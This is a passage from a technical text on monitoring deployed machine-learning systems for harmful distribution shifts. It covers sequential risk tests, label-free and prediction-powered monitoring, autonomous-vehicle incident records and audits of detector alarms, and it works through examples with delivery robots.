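Such a label describes a stream, meaning everything the system received over some period. It helps the operator decide whether to retrain the robot or take it off the streets. Because it averages over past deliveries, it does not show how much harm to expect if the robot drives on when it meets its first open manhole.

Averages can also hide rare hazards. Suppose one delivery in 1,000 now ends in an open manhole, and the operator counts every failed delivery as a loss of 1. The average loss rises by only 0.1 percentage points, which is within almost any tolerance, so the shift would count as benign even though each of these failures wrecks a robot.

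Stream labels can still help evaluate a detector that scores single inputs. An evaluator can check whether the detector raised more alarms in harmful periods than in benign ones, much as the test of CALD did with batches of table rows. But each period supplies only one label, so a year of monthly periods gives twelve labels.

### A sequential test for harmful shift

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, turn the comparison of losses into a statistical test that an operator can run continuously. It has five parts:

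1. **Nominal risk.** Choose a loss with a fixed maximum, such as 1 for a failed delivery and 0 for a successful one. The nominal risk $R_S$ is the expected loss under the original conditions.
2. **Running risk.** This is the average expected loss over the first $t$ cases in use, $R_T^{(t)} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}[\ell_i]$. The conditions may differ from case to case.
3. **Tolerance.** The shift is harmful if the running risk ever exceeds $R_S + \varepsilon$.
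4. **Confidence bounds.** Nobody knows either risk exactly. The operator computes an upper bound $U$ on the nominal risk from labelled data, and a lower bound $L_t$ on the running risk from the losses so far.
5. **Alarm rule.** Raise an alarm the first time that $L_t > U + \varepsilon$.

The lower bound has to hold at every $t$ simultaneously. An ordinary confidence bound holds only for a sample size fixed in advance, so an operator who recomputes it every week risks another false alarm each time. If each weekly test used fresh data and had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year would be 93%.

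Let $\delta_S$ be the chance that $U$ is too low, and $\delta_T$ the chance that $L_t$ is ever too high. A false alarm requires at least one of these errors, so the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$. This guarantee does not depend on the kind of shift. With suitable bounds, it holds even if conditions keep drifting, provided the cases are independent.

Suppose 50 of a robot's last 1,000 deliveries before winter failed, the operator tolerates a rise of 5 percentage points, and $\delta_S$ and $\delta_T$ are both 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality adds 3.9 points to the observed 5%, so $U$ is 8.9% and the alarm line is 13.9%. For the lower bound, a simple method gives week $k$ a share $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$ of $\delta_T$. These shares add up to 1 over all future weeks. With 100 deliveries a week,

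$$L_k = \text{failure rate so far} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(\pi^2k^2/(6\,\delta_T)\right)}{2\cdot 100k}}$$

| Week of snow | Failures so far | Failure rate so far | Lower bound | Alarm (above 13.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 of 100 | 26.0% | 12.8% | No |
| 2 | 49 of 200 | 24.5% | 13.5% | No |
| 3 | 73 of 300 | 24.3% | 14.6% | Yes |

If rain had raised the failure rate only to 8%, the test would very probably never raise an alarm. The test could also miss a harmful shift. If the failure rate rose to a steady 12%, 7 points above the old rate, the lower bound would stay below 12% and so below the alarm line. With 10,000 labelled deliveries from before winter, the alarm line would fall to 11.2% and the test would eventually catch the change.

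Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter bounds, which adapt to how much the losses vary and so raise alarms sooner. Their simulations confirm that an ordinary bound, when checked continuously, soon exceeds its stated error rate. Splitting the allowed error rate across checks, as in the example, restores the guarantee but delays the alarm.

A running average also reacts slowly to a rise after a long period of low values. If the robot had ten normal weeks at 5% and then snow at 25%, the average would not pass 10% until the fourth week of snow. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas mention starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. This makes the guarantee much weaker. With $\delta = 0.05$, the average time to a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at least 20 steps.

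### Benign and harmful shifts in the experiments

In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas used two overlapping classes and changed only how common each was. They trained the classifier on data in which 25% of cases belonged to class 1, where its error rate works out to about 13%. That rate falls to about 9% if class 1 shrinks to 10% of the data and rises to about 26% if class 1 grows to 75%. A detector that responds to any change in class frequencies might flag both shifts, but only the second raises the error rate by more than the 5 points they tolerated. Their test raised alarms more often, and after fewer cases, as the loss of accuracy grew.

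They also compared their test with conformal test martingales, a method that accumulates evidence that data no longer behave like independent draws from one distribution. The martingales behaved similarly under a slow, benign drift (class 1 growing from 10% to 45%) and a slow, harmful one (from 50% to 85%). When the harmful shift had happened before monitoring began, the martingales did not grow, because the shifted cases were consistent with one another.

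Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and tested it on digits with motion blur, with a zigzag line across them, or moved within the picture. With a tolerance of 10 points, only moving the digit was consistently harmful, and five retrained networks gave the same result. They remark that this change looks the least harmful to a person, so a human labeller would probably have marked it benign.

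Researchers monitored a system on CIFAR-10 photographs with three levels of fog. The system outputs a set of possible classes and is counted wrong if the set omits the true class. Only the thickest fog consistently caused a harmful loss of coverage. Fog did less harm when the researchers set the system to output larger sets.

### Monitoring without labels

The test needs true outcomes, which are often expensive or slow to arrive. Without them, an operator has to make assumptions about the shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. The images stay the same, so a monitor that uses only images cannot detect the change. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) makes the same point about any shift that changes only the correct answers, since the model behaves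 exactly as before.

The problem is not confined to extreme cases. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data under every kind of shift. Suppose a robot treats every shiny patch of pavement as ice. In its training data, half the patches were icy, and 90% of icy patches and 40% of dry ones were shiny, so the rule was right 75% of the time. One week the share of shiny patches rises from 65% to 85%. Two explanations fit:

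| What changed | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|
| Ice became more common, and icy and dry patches look as they did before | Rises to 87% |
| Shiny patches became more common, and a shiny patch is as likely to be ice as before | Falls to 72% |

The unlabelled data are identical in both cases. With a tolerance of 2 points, one shift is harmful and the other is benign.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the missing outcomes with an error estimator, a second model that predicts how wrong the first will be on each input. These predictions are usually rough, so the method uses only how they rank the inputs. On labelled data, they choose a cut-off for the estimated error so that at least 80% of the inputs above it have high errors. In use, they track the share of inputs above the cut-off, then subtract the share that the estimator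 wrongly flagged on the labelled data and a margin for chance. This gives a lower bound on the share of high errors, which replaces $L_t$.

The bound is valid if wrong flags do not become more common in use. Amoukou and colleagues found that this assumption held in only about half of their tests, although violations were often smaller than one percentage point. The next table gives their results. Detectron works much like CALD, but trains a new classifier for each batch.

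| Test | Monitor | Harmful shifts flagged | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shifts in four datasets | Average estimated error | 67% | 41% |
| | Share of high errors | 83% | 11% |
| Census data from other US states and years | Average estimated error | 1% | 19% |
| | Share of high errors | 48% | 2% |
| Artificial shifts in one health dataset | Detectron | 98% | 60% |
| | Share of high errors | 74% | 4% |

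The first two rows use different hazard labels. Amoukou and colleagues counted a shift as harmful if the same monitor, given the true errors, would have raised an alarm. Of 7,273 artificial shifts, 1,218 were harmful by the average error and 2,971 by the share of high errors.

The artificial shifts came from leaving certain groups out of the first model's training data and bringing them back later. The paper describes removing these groups only from that training data, so the error estimator, which learned from separate data, had probably seen them. The census test is harder because each estimator learned from one state in 2014. In that test, the monitor missed about half of the harmful shifts but rarely raised a false alarm.

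If the estimator itself fails under the shift, the monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a real rise in errors. Suppose that on labelled data it flags 10% of a robot's deliveries, 8% correctly and 2% wrongly. In the first snow it flags 25%, which implies, before allowing for chance, that at least 23% have high errors. If the estimator was only reacting to the white background, the true share may still be 8%. Amoukou and colleagues argue that a large rise in wrong flags would need a shift aimed at the rare inputs with low error and high estimated error. But benign novelty could also cause such a rise if the estimator gives unfamiliar inputs high error estimates. Conversely, if a new kind of lock defeats the robot at a third of doors but doesn't raise the estimated errors, the monitor still flags 10% and raises no alarm.

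### A few true labels and many synthetic ones

A small number of true outcomes protects against both failures. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model supply synthetic labels for most cases and use the true labels to correct its bias. Their estimate of the risk at each step is

$$\hat R = \eta\,\bar\ell_{\text{synthetic, unlabelled}} + \left(\bar\ell_{\text{true, labelled}} - \eta\,\bar\ell_{\text{synthetic, labelled}}\right)$$

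where each $\bar\ell$ is an average loss and $\eta$ sets how much weight the synthetic labels get. Suppose a judge model looks at photographs of 1,500 delivered parcels and marks 10% as damaged. An employee checks another 100 parcels and finds 16% damaged, where the judge had marked 9%. With $\eta = 1$ the estimate is 10 + (16 − 9) = 17%. If snow confuses the judge so badly that it marks every parcel as intact, the estimate is 0 + (16 − 0) = 16%, which is simply the employee's figure.

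The estimate is correct on average even when the labelling model is bad, so the alarm rule keeps its guarantee against false alarms. A poor labelling model can still delay the alarm. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust $\eta$ using the previous 60 steps, giving less weight to synthetic labels that have not matched the true ones. With an inaccurate labelling model, this method performed about as well as the test that uses only true labels, while keeping $\eta$ fixed could do worse.

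The method needs the labelled cases to come from the same stream as the unlabelled ones. If the employee checked only parcels that customers had complained about, she might find 60% damaged, and the correction would make the estimate far too high.

In the main experiments, each step brought one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. These are the average alarm times in two of them:

| Task | Running risk passes the limit | Alarm, true and synthetic labels | Alarm, true labels only |
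|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with increasing noise | Step 600 | About 760 | About 800 |
| Language model given harder questions from step 200 | Step 280 | About 500 | About 530 |

A monitor without any true labels raised no alarm on the photographs during the test. Synthetic labels reduced the number of true labels needed by only 30 to 40 out of several hundred. On the question-answering task, the average time to alarm fell from 509 steps with the smallest labelling model to 450 with the strongest. Zhang and colleagues allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25% in most experiments, so an operator who wanted 5% would wait longer for an alarm.

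### Field records of automated vehicles

Regulators collect outcomes from automated vehicles, and an evaluator might hope to use these outcomes as hazard labels. One such outcome is a disengagement, when the automated system gives up control during a test drive or the human driver takes it. California required companies to report disengagements, and its records show how much the label depends on the reporting rules.

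According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles announcement *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*, companies logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to 30 November 2025. The companies' reports leave out tests in simulation, and companies do not have to report disengagements from driving under a deployment permit. If a company moved its cars from testing to deployment, their disengagements could disappear from the record even if the cars drove no differently.

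The California DMV proposed to replace disengagement reports with more precise measures of safety-relevant events. The new regulations date from 28 April 2026, according to background notes for a California State Assembly (2026) hearing. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking among the new measures, along with more collision data and the miles travelled. Reports of immobilised vehicles are especially useful for judging detectors. A car that stops in the road because its novelty detector raised an alarm may block an ambulance, so these reports could help to estimate the harm caused by false alarms.

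Crash reports record harm more directly. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), collects them under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). According to Mondaq's legal summary, *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, reportable crashes include those that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian, if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA describes these reports as a primary source of information about possible defects, which can lead to a recall in which the manufacturer has to fix every affected vehicle. A recall labels a recurring danger rather than a single crash, but it comes only after somebody has recognised the pattern.

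The labels contain errors too. NHTSA acknowledges that companies reporting under earlier versions of the order sometimes misclassified driver-assistance systems as fully automated ones, or the reverse. Companies can also revise a report, and NHTSA's charts use the latest version, so an evaluator who downloads the data at two different times may get different labels.

Crash reports also cover only crashes, so they include no harmless cases for comparison. Suppose a fleet meets a million scenes, 100 of which end in a crash, and its novelty detector flags 60 of those 100 before the crash. If the detector flags 1% of all scenes, a flagged scene is about 150 times as likely to end in a crash as an unflagged one. If it flags 60% of all scenes, the flags give no information about crashes. Only the company's own logs contain the number of flagged scenes that ended safely.

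Comparing hazardous with benign novelty also requires those logs, because neither the crash reports nor the measures the DMV names would include either the unusual scenes that the car handled well or the detector's scores for them.

### When an alarm hides the outcome

Even complete logs lack some outcomes once a detector's alarms can change what the system does. If a robot stops whenever its detector raises an alarm, nobody sees what would have happened if it had driven on. The outcome is also unknown when a test driver disengages an automated vehicle, because the driver may have prevented a collision or interrupted a safe manoeuvre.

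Suppose a fleet of robots meets 10,000 unfamiliar scenes. The detector flags 1,000 of them, and the robots stop and wait for help. Driving on would have caused a crash in 50 of these scenes, so the detector's precision is 5%. The other 9,000 scenes lead to nine crashes, so the detector catches 50 of the 59 hazards, or 85%. The log doesn't record the 50 crashes that stopping prevented. It contains only the nine that happened without an alarm, which could make alarms seem to mark the safer scenes. Precision calculated from the log would be 0% if every alarm without a crash counted as false, and 100% if every alarm counted as a prevented crash.

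The gap also affects the sequential test. A good detector keeps the running loss low during a dangerous shift, so the test may classify the shift as benign. That label is correct for the robot with its detector, but testing whether the detector can recognise hazardous shifts requires the robot's loss without it. In a simulator, evaluators can compare the two directly with paired runs. On the street, they have three partial remedies.

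In silent running, the detector records its alarms but does not act on them, so the outcomes are the same as they would be without it. This adds little risk when people already check every decision, as when a radiologist reads every scan that a model has classified. A delivery robot, however, would drive into hazards that the detector could have helped it avoid. A safety driver reduces the danger, but each intervention hides what would have happened without it. An older detector left active during the trial also hides the outcome whenever it stops the robot.

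**Replay in simulation.** Engineers rebuild a scene from the sensor recordings and let the robot continue in the simulator as if there had been no alarm. They can do this for every alarm without putting anyone at risk. But the simulator contains only what the sensors recorded and what the engineers added, so it will lack black ice that the camera did not capture. Real road users may also react differently from the simulated ones. Engineers can estimate the error by replaying scenes that raised no alarm, where they know the real outcome, though the flagged scenes are probably stranger and harder to rebuild.

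**Random audits of alarms.** The operator picks a tenth of the alarms at random and, for each one, sends an employee who lets the robot continue at a crawl and stops it just before any contact. If 5 of 100 audited alarms would have ended in a crash, the estimated precision is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 11%. At that precision, about 50 of all 1,000 alarms were for real hazards. Nine more crashes occurred without an alarm, so the detector caught an estimated 85% of hazards (about 65% to 93% across the confidence interval). The audited alarms have to be chosen at random because an employee who picked the ones that looked most serious would overestimate the detector's precision.

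The operator can audit some alarms more often than others if she weights the results. If she audits one in ten low-scoring alarms and one in two high-scoring ones, each audited low-scoring alarm counts as ten and each audited high-scoring alarm counts as two. She could also have a judge model label the unaudited alarms and use the audits to correct its bias, as Zhang and colleagues describe.

Running an audit at very low speed, however, changes the situation. A robot that would have hit a cyclist at full speed may miss her at walking pace. For some alarms even a slow audit is too dangerous, so the operator can only use replay or rebuild the scene on a closed track with a dummy in place of the cyclist.
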